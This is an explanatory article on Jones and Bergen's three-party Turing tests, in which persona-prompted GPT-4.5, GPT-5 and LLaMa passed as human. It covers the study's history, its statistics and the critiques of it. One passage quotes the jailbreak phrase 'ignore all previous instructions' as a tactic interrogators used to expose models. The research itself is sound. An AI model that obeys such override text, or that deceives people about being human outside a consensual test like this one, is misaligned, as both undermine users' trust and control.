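# Jones and Bergen's claim that large language models pass a three-party Turing test

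## The Turing test and the earlier GPT-4 studies

The Turing test assesses whether people can tell a machine from a person in a typed conversation. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, reported that machines now pass it. In their experiments, people chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to play a particular character. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

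GPT-4.5 is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to instructions and the preceding conversation. Cameron Jones, now at Stony Brook University, and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego had already run two rounds of Turing tests on older LLMs, and some of those results also looked like passes at first glance. Whether they were passes depends on what score counts as matching a human, which varies with the form of the test.

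### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with one that an experiment could answer. He began with a parlour game that involves no machine. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and questions them both. They type their answers so that their voices don't identify them. At the end, the interrogator must say which of them is the man. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, so if asked about his hair, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought that her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully, though insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, since the man can type the same thing.

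Turing then gave the man's part to a machine. His new question was whether interrogators would make as many mistakes against the machine as they make against a man. This standard is relative, with no percentage fixed in advance. If men fooled interrogators three times in ten, a machine would have to do the same to match them. Later in the paper, Turing described a slightly different contest, in which a man takes the woman's place and the machine plays against him. Most modern versions resemble this second contest. The witnesses, Turing's word for the parties being questioned, are one human and one machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. Scholars still dispute which version and what score should count as passing.

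The conversation can cover any topic. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The respondent pauses for about thirty seconds before answering the sum, and the answer is wrong by a hundred. Turing does not comment on the error, but he does remark that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine posing as a person can instead give itself away by doing arithmetic too quickly and accurately.

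Separately from the rules of the game, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The machine would therefore fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time. Turing did not present this figure as a pass mark in that passage, and an interrogator who is right 70% of the time still does much better than chance.

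### ELIZA and Eugene Goostman

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described an early conversational program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Keywords in a typed sentence triggered rules that broke it into pieces, and further rules reassembled some of the pieces into a reply. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, played a psychotherapist, a role in which turning a statement back into a question seems natural. ELIZA has no model of the world and learns nothing from text, but people still attributed human qualities to it, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect. Jones and Bergen included the DOCTOR version in all their experiments as a weak opponent that attentive interrogators should recognise as a machine.

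The University of Reading revived Turing's 70% figure in June 2014, when it announced in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had become the first program to pass the test, at an event the university had organised. Goostman played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, whose age and second language excused gaps in his knowledge and mistakes in his English. It convinced 10 of 30 judges, or 33%, that it was human in five-minute chats, according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. Murray Shanahan, the professor in that title, was one of several AI researchers who rejected the university's claim.

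A score of 33% counts as a pass only if Turing's forecast is treated as a pass mark. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, also points out that the judges could answer that both of their conversation partners were human, or that both were machines, so they didn't face the forced choice of Turing's game.

### The two-party studies of GPT-4

Jones and Bergen began with a simpler two-party test, in which the interrogator talks to a single witness, human or machine, and judges whether it is human. This form is easier to run because a game against a machine needs only one person online. A witness's pass rate is the share of its games in which the interrogator judges it to be human.

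Jones and Bergen ran the first study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), on a public website and recruited players through social media. They built 45 machine witnesses by combining two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4, with different instructions and settings. Each game lasted at most five minutes, and messages were limited to 300 characters. The software delayed the machines' replies to imitate human typing. It also assigned the more successful witnesses to more games, so their success rates were measured more precisely. The researchers analysed 4,730 of the 6,845 games. They excluded most of the others because the interrogator had already met three machines in a row and might have expected another.

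GPT-4 did best with a set of instructions, codenamed Dragon, to be young, sassy and terse, to type mostly in lower case with spelling mistakes, and to be bad at maths. Interrogators judged this witness human in 49.7% of 855 games. With the worst instructions, the rate was 6%, though over only 18 games. The rate was 22% for ELIZA and 20% for the best GPT-3.5 witness.

Human witnesses scored 66%. Dragon's result was not statistically different from 50%, but it was clearly below the human score. Jones and Bergen called the outcome ambiguous. They also listed reasons to distrust the human score: nobody had an incentive to play well, and some human witnesses pretended to be machines for fun. Both problems would tend to make the machines look better by comparison.

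Jones and Bergen (2024) followed up with a controlled experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They registered their hypotheses beforehand and recruited 500 people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each person played once. Some served as human witnesses, and the others were randomly assigned to question GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a human for five minutes. Both LLMs received a lightly edited version of the Dragon instructions.

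GPT-4's pass rate was 54%, with a plausible range of 44% to 63%. ELIZA's was 22% and the human witnesses' was 67%. A score near 50% might mean only that interrogators were guessing or that the experiment was too small to detect anything, so the rule Jones and Bergen had settled on required them to check first that interrogators could spot ELIZA. ELIZA scored well below 50% and GPT-4 did not, so GPT-4 passed under that rule.

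The rule is generous, because interrogators in the same experiment judged real people human significantly more often than they did GPT-4, so they were detecting some difference between the two. GPT-3.5 scored 50%, which Jones and Bergen had not predicted, and the rule would have to count that as a pass too. In the public study, GPT-3.5 with the original Dragon instructions had scored 14%, though in only 28 games. Such a large jump for an old model suggests that the pass rate depends heavily on who the interrogators are and what they expect.

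In the conference version of this study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a second population, undergraduates, and gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4o scored 77%, the figure that the 2026 paper cites, while human witnesses scored 71%. The 2024 abstract had presented the GPT-4 result as the first robust demonstration of any system passing a two-party test. The published abstract qualified this claim with "on some interpretations".

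### Why 50% misleads in a two-party test

In 2024, Jones and Bergen defended the 50% line as the point at which interrogators do no better than chance at identifying machines. But a two-party pass rate depends both on how well interrogators can distinguish the two and on how readily they say "human". An interrogator who called every witness human would give the machine a pass rate of 100%, and one who called every witness a machine would give it 0%, though neither would have shown any ability to tell humans from machines.

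The human pass rate separates the two. Suppose an interrogator meets humans and machines equally often. Let *h* be the pass rate of the humans and *m* that of the machine. The interrogator is right about a human with probability *h* and right about a machine with probability 1 − *m*, so the overall accuracy is

½*h* + ½(1 − *m*) = ½ + ½(*h* − *m*).

This equals one half exactly when *m* = *h*, so parity in a two-party test means matching the human score, whatever that score is. The formula gives the following results for the three studies.

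| Study | Model | Machine pass rate | Human pass rate | Accuracy with an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public online, 2023 | GPT-4, best instructions | 49.7% | 66% | about 58% |
| Prolific, 2024 | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | about 57% |
| Undergraduates, 2025 | GPT-4o | 77% | 71% | about 47% |

GPT-4's 54% was four points above a 50% threshold but 13 points below the rate for people in the same experiment. GPT-4o scored 77%, which was 27 points above that threshold but only six points above the rate for real students. Giunti illustrates the difference between these comparisons with an example in which interrogators call a machine human 50% of the time and call people human 75% of the time, so the machine has not matched the people. On this view, 50% is the right threshold in a three-party test, but a machine in a two-party test has to match the human rate.

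Interrogators judged real people to be human only about two thirds of the time. Jones and Bergen argue that this rate falls as machines improve. People are easy to recognise when chatbots are poor, but once interrogators believe that a machine could write almost anything, they start to suspect people as well. In the public study, interrogators leaned towards the verdict "AI" in general, perhaps because they assumed few humans were online or hated the idea of being fooled.

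### What a second witness changes

In a three-party test, an interrogator questions a human and a machine in separate chats and must choose which is the human. The machine's score is now its win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator chooses it as the human. Interrogator accuracy is 100% minus the win rate, because the interrogator is wrong in every game the machine wins.

Jones and Bergen give several reasons for expecting the three-party test to be harder for machines. The interrogator can compare the machine's answers with a real person's answers to the same questions. In a two-party test, the interrogator can compare them only with their own idea of how people write, and a machine can exploit mistakes in that idea.

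The interrogator also knows the base rate, the proportion of humans among the witnesses, which is one in two in every game. Players of the public study had to guess it, and an even split would have been a bad guess because only 793 of the 4,730 analysed games, about one in six, had a human witness.

The forced choice also gives the 50% line a new meaning, because an interrogator's general suspicion or trust no longer affects the score. Someone who would have called both witnesses machines, or both human, in separate games now has to pick one as the human. If interrogators cannot tell the witnesses apart, the machine wins about half its games. Jones and Bergen write that a machine that does well in a two-party test might easily be mistaken for a human, while one that reaches 50% in a three-party test is indistinguishable from one. Random guessing would also produce 50%, so ELIZA has to stay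 in the design.

A drawback of adding a second witness is that a machine can win a three-party test either because it plays well or because the person beside it comes across as stiff or evasive. In 2024, Jones and Bergen argued that the two-party test has the advantage that its result does not depend on how well another player's behaviour fits what interrogators expect of a human.

In earlier three-party tests of LLMs, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time, according to Jones and Bergen, though some of the evidence for that figure is limited. One test consisted of ten games with ChatGPT-4. Interrogators got nine right, but Giunti argues that so little data cannot fully justify the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails. In another test, GPT-4 Turbo played without a time limit, and all but one participant identified the machine. Jones and Bergen's two-party games, in which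 GPT-4 passed 54% of the time, stopped at five minutes, so the addition of a second witness may explain only part of the difference in results.

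## The three-party experiments and their results

Jones and Bergen's three-party experiments were far larger than the ten-game trial of ChatGPT-4. They first recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, who earned course credit and had an average age of 21. After analysing the students' results, they repeated the experiment with 158 paid workers on Prolific, whose average age was 39. They analysed 1,023 games from the two groups.

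The March 2025 preprint contained only these two experiments. For the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026, Jones and Bergen added a third, with 15-minute games and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5. They registered their hypotheses in advance for each experiment.

### How a game worked

Software paired participants in an online lobby, randomly made one the interrogator and the other the human witness, and then selected a machine as the second witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side and knew that one witness was human and the other an AI, as Jones explained in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The interrogator wrote first in both windows. Players could send only one message at a time, of up to 300 characters, and neither witness could see the other's conversation.

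A game ended after five minutes, or earlier if the interrogator was ready to decide. The interrogator then chose one witness as the human, rated their confidence on a slider and typed a reason. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes, with eight messages in each conversation, so a typical interrogator saw only about four replies from each witness before deciding.

Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness, in random order. They did not find out after a round whether the verdict was right, unlike players of the public version that UC San Diego researchers run online, who can use that feedback to improve.

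### The machine witnesses and their instructions

The experiments used six machine witnesses. GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each appeared in two versions, one with a persona prompt and one with a no-persona prompt. The other two were ELIZA and GPT-4o with the no-persona prompt. Each machine message followed a short delay, so that an instant reply could not expose the machine. The delay grew with the length of that message and of the one before it.

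In the no-persona prompt, Jones and Bergen briefly told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and added, "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human." They also supplied background facts, including the instructions that human players received, details of the chat interface and news from after the model's training had ended. They included facts that participants would know about their own situation, such as the current psychology courses for the undergraduates and what the study paid the Prolific workers.

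The persona prompt contained the same kind of background and also told the model to use slang and play a 19-year-old whom Jones and Bergen describe as "introverted, knowledgeable about internet culture". The human witnesses had no character to play.

Jones and Bergen chose GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1-405B and the persona because these did best in a pilot study of seven LLMs and five prompts. The main experiments used new games, so lucky results in the pilot could not inflate the win rates. But those rates are for the strongest combinations of model and prompt the researchers had found, and a typical chatbot would probably do worse.

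Each participant played four rounds as interrogator, one each against GPT-4.5 with the persona, LLaMa with the persona, one of the two no-persona versions, and either GPT-4o or ELIZA. The two persona witnesses therefore played roughly twice as many games as each of the other four, which made the estimates of their win rates more precise.

### Win rates

The table gives each machine's win rate, with the number of wins and games in brackets.

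| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69.2% (74 of 107) | 75.5% (111 of 147) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45.4% (49 of 108) | 64.7% (90 of 139) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26.4% (14 of 53) | 47.1% (33 of 70) |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 27.7% (18 of 65) | 42.1% (32 of 76) |
| ELIZA | 18.3% (11 of 60) | 27.4% (20 of 73) |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 16.7% (9 of 54) | 25.4% (18 of 71) |

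GPT-4.5 with the persona beat the human witness in about 70% of games among the undergraduates and about 75% among the Prolific workers. Its overall win rate was 73%, so interrogators identified it correctly in 27% of games. LLaMa with the persona won 56% overall, but its win rates in the two groups differed by 19 points.

Without the persona, GPT-4.5's overall win rate fell to 36% and LLaMa's to 38%. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that requires. The missing persona may also explain much of GPT-4o's poor result, since the same model had a pass rate of 77% in the two-party study of undergraduates when it played a character.

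### What counts as a pass

Jones and Bergen tested two hypotheses about the persona witnesses. The main one was that interrogators would be unable to identify the real human, so the machine's win rate would not be significantly below 50%. The second, more demanding one was that interrogators would pick the machine as the human more often than they picked the real person, with a win rate significantly above 50%.

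An experiment supports the main hypothesis by failing to find that interrogators can tell a machine from a person. This is awkward because inattentive interrogators who picked at random would give every machine a win rate near 50%, and every machine would pass. Including ELIZA guards against this. If interrogators can tell ELIZA from people, they are paying some attention and the game gives them enough information to catch at least a weak machine. ELIZA's win rate was far below 50% in both groups (P < 0.001), so the experiments passed this check.

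The statistic behind these comparisons is *z*, which measures how far a win rate lies from 50% relative to the uncertainty in the data. The paper prints its values without the arithmetic, but a short recalculation from the wins and losses reproduces them. It starts from the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses, which is zero when a machine wins exactly half its games, and divides this by its standard error:

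*z* = ln(wins / losses) / √(1/wins + 1/losses)

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 111 games and lost 36 among the Prolific workers, which gives

*z* = ln(111/36) / √(1/111 + 1/36) = 1.126 / 0.192 ≈ 5.87.

By convention, a result is significant in a test for a difference in either direction when *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A value of 5.87 would be extremely unlikely if interrogators were guessing. Based on the same data, the true win rate plausibly lies between about 68% and 82%. Among the undergraduates, *z* was 3.86, so GPT-4.5 with the persona met the more demanding standard in both groups.

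This formula treats all games as independent, although participants played several. Each interrogator met GPT-4.5 with the persona only once, which limits the problem on their side. But a human witness played four games and could face the same machine more than once, so one unconvincing person could lose to it several times. The true uncertainty may therefore be somewhat larger than the formula implies, but with a *z* of 5.87 the result would still be significant.

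The weaker standard is much easier to satisfy, particularly with few games. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 games and lost 44 among the Prolific workers:

*z* = ln(32/44) / √(1/32 + 1/44) = −0.318 / 0.232 ≈ −1.37.

A one-sided test for a shortfall requires a *z* below about −1.64, so this win rate of 42% was not significantly below chance. If the machine had kept the same win rate over twice as many games, which is about how many GPT-4.5 with the persona played, *z* would have been about −1.94 and the machine would have failed. The no-persona version's result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 32% to 53%, a range that includes both parity and a clear human advantage. Among the undergraduates, both no-persona LLMs had win rates significantly below 50%, and Jones and Bergen conclude that these versions do not robustly pass.

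LLaMa with the persona falls between these cases. It met the more demanding standard among the Prolific workers (*z* = 3.42). Among the undergraduates it won 49 games and lost 59 (*z* = −0.96), so it passed only in the sense that its win rate was not significantly below 50%. The plausible range for that win rate is 36% to 55%. The paper contains two errors about this test that don't affect the result. It prints a P value of 0.08, although a *z* of −0.96 corresponds to about 0.17, and it once gives the *z* as −0.193, apparently by confusing it with the standard error of 0.193.

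Jones and Bergen also compared the LLMs with ELIZA directly. Both LLMs given the persona did significantly better than ELIZA in both groups, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 without the persona did not in either group. For GPT-4.5, this is partly because the number of games was small. Among the Prolific workers, GPT-4.5 without the persona scored 42% and ELIZA 27%, a difference that narrowly missed significance.

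### The 15-minute replication

Interrogators in the first two experiments could end a game early, so it is hard to tell from those data whether more time would have helped them. Accuracy was slightly higher in longer games, but this could easily have been chance (P = 0.17). The link was clearer in games against LLaMa. Against ELIZA, accuracy was lower in longer games, possibly because interrogators who spotted the machine quickly ended the game early.

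In the third experiment, Jones and Bergen made every game last the full 15 minutes. They recruited 205 participants through Prolific. Each played two rounds as interrogator and two as witness, for a total of 396 games. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. The machine witnesses were ELIZA and two LLMs given the persona prompt, LLaMa-3.1-405B and GPT-5.

Jones and Bergen replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 because the older model was no longer available. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its programming interface on 14 July 2025, according to *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models. OpenAI recommended GPT-4.1 as a substitute, but Jones and Bergen considered GPT-5 the closest replacement. On 23 July 2026, OpenAI also shut down the GPT-5 chat model they used, so other researchers can no longer rerun either model through that interface. Researchers can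 still repeat the LLaMa part of the work because Meta has published the model's weights, the numbers that define the trained model.

GPT-5 won 59% of its 150 games, LLaMa 56% of its 151 and ELIZA 17% of its 95. Interrogators again recognised ELIZA, but neither LLM's win rate was significantly below 50%, so both passed. The evidence that GPT-5 outperformed people is much weaker than it was for GPT-4.5. The P value for GPT-5 was 0.023 before correction and 0.05 after, which Jones and Bergen call marginally significant. LLaMa's win rate was not significantly above 50%.

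LLaMa offers the cleanest comparison between the two time limits, since the model, the persona and the recruitment platform stayed the same. Its win rate among Prolific workers was 65% in the five-minute games and 56% in the 15-minute games. ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Neither drop is significant on its own when recalculated with the same log-odds method (|*z*| is about 1.6 for each), but both are in the direction one would expect if extra time helps interrogators. GPT-5 also scored 16 points lower than GPT-4.5, but the model changed as well as the time limit. Within the 15-minute experiment, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

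### What interrogators asked and noticed

Jones and Bergen classified the interrogators' strategies in the five-minute games, allowing more than one per game. The most common was small talk, such as asking about the witness's day or job, which interrogators used in 61% of games. In half of the games they probed social and emotional qualities, for instance by asking for opinions or testing the witness's sense of humour. In 19% they asked directly whether the witness was human. In only 12% did they ask about knowledge, reasoning or current events, which were grouped as one category.

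Interrogators rarely used the strategies that had the highest accuracy. Some typed something strange, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes. Others tried a jailbreak, a message intended to make an LLM abandon its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". These messages may work because they are unlike the conversations the model usually handles, or the people who thought of them may have been better interrogators anyway. Jones and Bergen did not assign strategies at random, so their data do not distinguish between these explanations. Questions about the weather or about human experiences, such as being in love, were among the least effective. LLMs can imitate a great deal of human writing on these subjects.

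When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often cited linguistic style, which made up 27% of reasons. They could take a typo or an informal phrase as a sign of a human. The next most common reason, at 23%, was the flow of the interaction, such as one witness repeatedly avoiding questions or one conversation going more smoothly. Many interrogators reported only a gut feeling.

Verdicts tended to be more accurate when interrogators focused on how a witness handled questions, such as whether it always asked one back. Ignorance was also a useful cue, and one interrogator chose a witness as the human because "They didn't know something that any AI should know." To imitate people well, a model must therefore hide some of what it knows. Expectations about AI also helped ELIZA, which won some of its games because interrogators found it sarcastic or too rude to be a machine.

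The undergraduates identified the human more often than the Prolific workers did against each of the six machines. They asked more logic and maths questions, while Prolific workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. These differences don't explain the gap, because the undergraduates were more accurate with nearly every strategy. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on common ground with the human witness, such as current slang or places to eat on campus. However, shared culture doesn't always give interrogators an advantage. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested an LLM in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

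Jones and Bergen tested whether traits such as age, knowledge of LLMs and frequency of chatbot use predicted accuracy, and none did in both five-minute experiments. Gender, the number of games completed and opinions about how intelligent AI is had significant effects among the Prolific workers, but not among the undergraduates. The undergraduates' estimates of their own accuracy rose with their real accuracy, while the Prolific workers' estimates did not. In the 15-minute experiment, no demographic variable had a significant effect.

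In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Rathi, Bergen and Jones had 50 participants each read and judge 50 transcripts of two-party games. Again, neither knowledge of LLMs nor experience with them made a significant difference. However, Jones and Bergen's earlier public two-party study found that people who knew more about LLMs, or had played more games, were more accurate. That study had over four times as many games as the two five-minute experiments together, so those newer experiments may have missed a modest benefit.

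## Whether the experiments meet Turing's standard

Jones and Bergen's conclusion depends on the claims that they ran Turing's test and that interrogators could not pick out the human. If both are true, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and LLaMa passed when they played the persona. Critics of the first claim point to the short games, the weak incentives and the persona prompt. The second claim is puzzling because interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human far more often than they would have by guessing.

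### Three standards for passing

Turing's paper contains two alternatives to the 50% standard that Jones and Bergen used: his forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time, and his comparison with the game in which a man imitates a woman.

The comparison requires a score from the man-woman game, which Jones and Bergen did not run. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) reports one from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, where interrogators told the man from the woman in 16 of 37 games, or 43%. The table uses this figure and shows the results of applying all three standards to the five-minute experiments, with the undergraduates and Prolific workers combined.

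| Machine witness | Interrogator accuracy | Not significantly above 50%? | 70% or lower? | 43% or lower? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 27% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 44% | Yes | Yes | Roughly level |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 62% | Prolific workers only | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 64% | Prolific workers only | Yes | No |
| ELIZA | 77% | No | No | No |
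| GPT-4o, no persona | 79% | No | No | No |

The 70% threshold is too lenient to support much of a claim about modern AI. GPT-4.5 without the persona meets it overall, although the undergraduates identified it correctly 72% of the time. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, misses it by only three points among the Prolific workers, who recognised it in 73% of games.

Temtsin and colleagues also reject the 70% figure as a criterion. They note that in a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said a machine's success was "at least 100 years" away, only two years after he had forecast that machines would reach the 70% level in about fifty years. Either he had become much more pessimistic, or he thought passing required more than that level.

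The man-woman standard is closest to Turing's wording, but 37 games give only a rough benchmark. Interrogators' accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 59%, which includes 50%. The Canterbury interrogators also played in a laboratory with no time limit, so their score may not apply to Prolific workers with five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues could not distinguish the man-woman score from chance, though they recommend that future studies include the game. Until then, 50% is a reasonable substitute, and both persona witnesses meet it.

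### Time

Turing mentioned five minutes of questioning only in his forecast. Jones and Bergen treat it as his suggested length for the test and note that other researchers have adopted it as a convention. Their design therefore combines the forecast's time limit with a much stricter threshold than the forecast's 70%. Temtsin and colleagues object that Turing set no time limit for the game, and that time pressure may lead interrogators to use simpler strategies.

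They ran their own human-machine game without a time limit. The interrogator and the human witness sat in separate rooms, practised with the software first and played only once. The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4.5. In 37 games, only one interrogator mistook the machine for the human. Half of the games lasted longer than about 12 minutes.

This contrasts sharply with GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, but the studies differed in much more than the time limit. Temtsin and colleagues told their model, GPT-4-Turbo, to play a Canterbury student and make grammatical errors, but also to answer "in formal language" and seldom ask questions. Jones and Bergen's persona used slang. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators correctly identified GPT-4o without the persona as the machine nearly four times in five, so GPT-4-Turbo with a formal style might well have failed a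 short test too.

The Canterbury data also offer little evidence that time was decisive. Only four games ended within five minutes, and the interrogators were right in all of them. In a regression across both types of game, duration had no significant effect on accuracy. However, interrogators gave only one wrong verdict in the human-machine game, so the regression could hardly have detected an effect there.

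Jones and Bergen's main reply is their 15-minute replication, in which GPT-5 and LLaMa still passed. Temtsin and colleagues respond that the models won by a narrower margin than GPT-4.5 had in five minutes, and that a longer or unlimited game might change the outcome. It might, but the change of model could also explain the narrower margin. Jones and Bergen also suggest tests lasting an hour or more.

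The Finnish experiment in *Cultural Competence in Context* went some way towards this. It had no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, yet judges were right only about half the time. But each participant was judging one game while answering questions in another, and the average judge asked the witnesses only about five questions.

The number of replies may matter more than the length of the game. A commenter on an internet forum informally reanalyzed the open transcripts from the five-minute games and found that human witnesses started to beat the best GPT witness once they had sent seven or eight replies. The machine typed its replies about three times as fast as the human witnesses did, and a substantial share of its wins came against people who barely responded. If this is right, GPT-4.5's 73% win rate was partly due to human witnesses who said too little.

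It doesn't follow that interrogators would have done better with more time. People who reply often are probably also more engaged and more convincing, so the count may partly measure how good a witness they are. In the 15-minute games, each side typically sent about 11 messages, well past the commenter's threshold, yet GPT-5 still won most of its games and interrogators who exchanged more messages did no better.

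*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) compares interrogators' accuracy across conversations of different lengths, using 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute experiments. Accuracy stayed near chance at most lengths and did not rise steadily with length. However, the longest conversations were rare, and the mix of machines varied with length.

### Participants and incentives

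Using lay interrogators is consistent with what Turing wrote. His forecast concerned an average interrogator, and Temtsin and colleagues quote his 1952 remark that the questioner "should not be expert" about machines. For this reason, they excluded people with a background in computer science or philosophy from their own human-machine game. It would be useful to know whether AI researchers can reliably spot GPT-4.5, but their success wouldn't invalidate a pass by Turing's standard.

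Motivation is a more serious problem. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) criticise the five-minute experiments for offering no bonus for correct verdicts and not checking whether participants had understood the rules. They also argue that playing both roles could have confused people, and that someone who caught one machine might have looked for the same signs in the next and missed a different model. They take interrogators' failure to spot ELIZA in about a quarter of games as evidence that the setting was flawed.

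Jones and Bergen point instead to ELIZA's below-chance score and to the reasons people gave for choosing it. They accept that incentives, practice with feedback or expert interrogators might change the results, and leave these to future studies.

ELIZA's score also allows a rough estimate of how much careless interrogators could matter. Suppose that a share *g* of them chose at random and the rest always recognised ELIZA. Its win rate would then be *g*/2. ELIZA won 23% of its five-minute games, so *g* would be about 47%. This is a pessimistic figure, because it treats everyone who had a reason for choosing ELIZA as a guesser. Now suppose that the same share guessed when they met GPT-4.5 with the persona, and call its win rate among the other interrogators *w*:

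0.73 = 0.47 × 0.5 + 0.53 × *w*

This gives a *w* of about 0.93. Guessing pulls every win rate towards 50%, so GPT-4.5's lead would have been larger without the guessers. For GPT-4.5 without the persona, the same calculation lowers the win rate from 36% to less than 25%. Guessing could therefore make a failing machine look like a borderline pass, but it could not produce a win rate of 73%.

Careless human witnesses could make it easier for a model to pass, as the forum commenter's observation about unresponsive people suggests. ELIZA's low score does not rule this out, since even a half-hearted human may seem more natural than ELIZA.

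Rahimov and colleagues tried to fix these problems in an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another platform for paid online work. Each interrogator questioned a person and a machine for five minutes. Participants saw only the instructions for their own role and had to pass a short quiz. If the interrogator was right, the interrogator and the human witness both earned double pay. The machine fooled interrogators in 9 of 31 games when it was prompted to act human, but in only 2 of 29 without that prompt.

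These results do not show that better incentives would have exposed GPT-4.5. The machine was Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the LLaMa model that passed has 405 billion. Rahimov and colleagues also compared their design with a two-minute test that had a single witness, no quiz and no bonus. In that test, people were right in 18 of the 41 games with the prompt. But the two designs differed in so many ways that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the bonus.

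### Who deserves credit for the persona

Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, objects that the researchers had to coach the model to play a slangy, introverted young person, so it succeeded largely through tricks. He adds that ELIZA beat ChatGPT when they left out the persona. But ELIZA beat only GPT-4o, by 23% to 21%, and that gap is too small to mean anything.

Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system depends on human instructions, including ELIZA, whose rules a programmer wrote. An LLM with no prompt would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI. Developers could also remove the need for a prompt by training a model further until it behaved like the persona by default.

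This is a good defence of the claim that a system passed, if the system includes its prompt. It is less convincing for the model alone, since GPT-4.5 did poorly when the prompt gave it the goal but no character. Jones and Bergen accept that this matters and leave open how far the results depend on the exact wording of their persona.

The Finnish researchers reduced their own contribution by asking the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to suggest a prompt for the imitator. According to *Cultural Competence in Context*, they described the experiment to the model, and it proposed an ordinary Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes briefly, hesitates, forgets details and avoids lists. The researchers added only an instruction to make each answer about as long as the human's, so that length would not be a clue. Judges then did no better than chance. So a newer model could invent a suitable character when asked for one,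 and much of the credit for that performance belongs to the model.

The Finnish result is less precise than Jones and Bergen's. Excluding the three undecided games, judges were right in 17 of 33, so their accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%.

### Results from other formats

People are better at telling humans from LLMs in some other recent tests. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 LLM agents into anonymous group chats. Each group had four members and three minutes to talk. Everyone acted as both witness and judge, and nobody knew how many of the others were human. The people answered correctly 72% of the time, even though an answer counted as correct only if it named every human in the room and nobody else. Random guessing would be correct one time in eight.

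The machines in those chats ran on four freely available models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Di Maio and colleagues gave each machine a personality, but the machines still wrote messages more than three times as long as the people's, which averaged about five words. They also made only about half as many spelling mistakes.

*Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations, and human evaluators were right 73% of the time. Speech adds clues that Turing removed when he had his players type, so a machine that fails this test might still pass his.

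Accuracy in these experiments did not consistently increase with the length of the game. People did well in three-minute group chats with small models and no better than chance in Finnish games that lasted half an hour or more. They also did very well against the formal GPT-4-Turbo. The designs differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of length, but the choice of model and prompt seems at least as important.

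### More human than humans

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, so it must have differed from the people it played against in ways that interrogators picked up on. Reversing every verdict would have identified the human 73% of the time. Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine should never outperform people in a test of this kind, and that interrogator accuracy below 50% is a sign that the researchers ran the experiment incorrectly.

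Jones and Bergen answer that interrogators, who cannot observe humanlikeness directly, compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and AIs behave. A machine can match their idea of a person better than a real person does, and it can also avoid the habits they expect from an AI.

In the Finnish transcripts, for example, judges cited colloquial language in 23 assessments as a sign that the writer was human. According to *Cultural Competence in Context*, they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided in the other six. They had noticed a real difference, but the model was usually the one writing colloquially.

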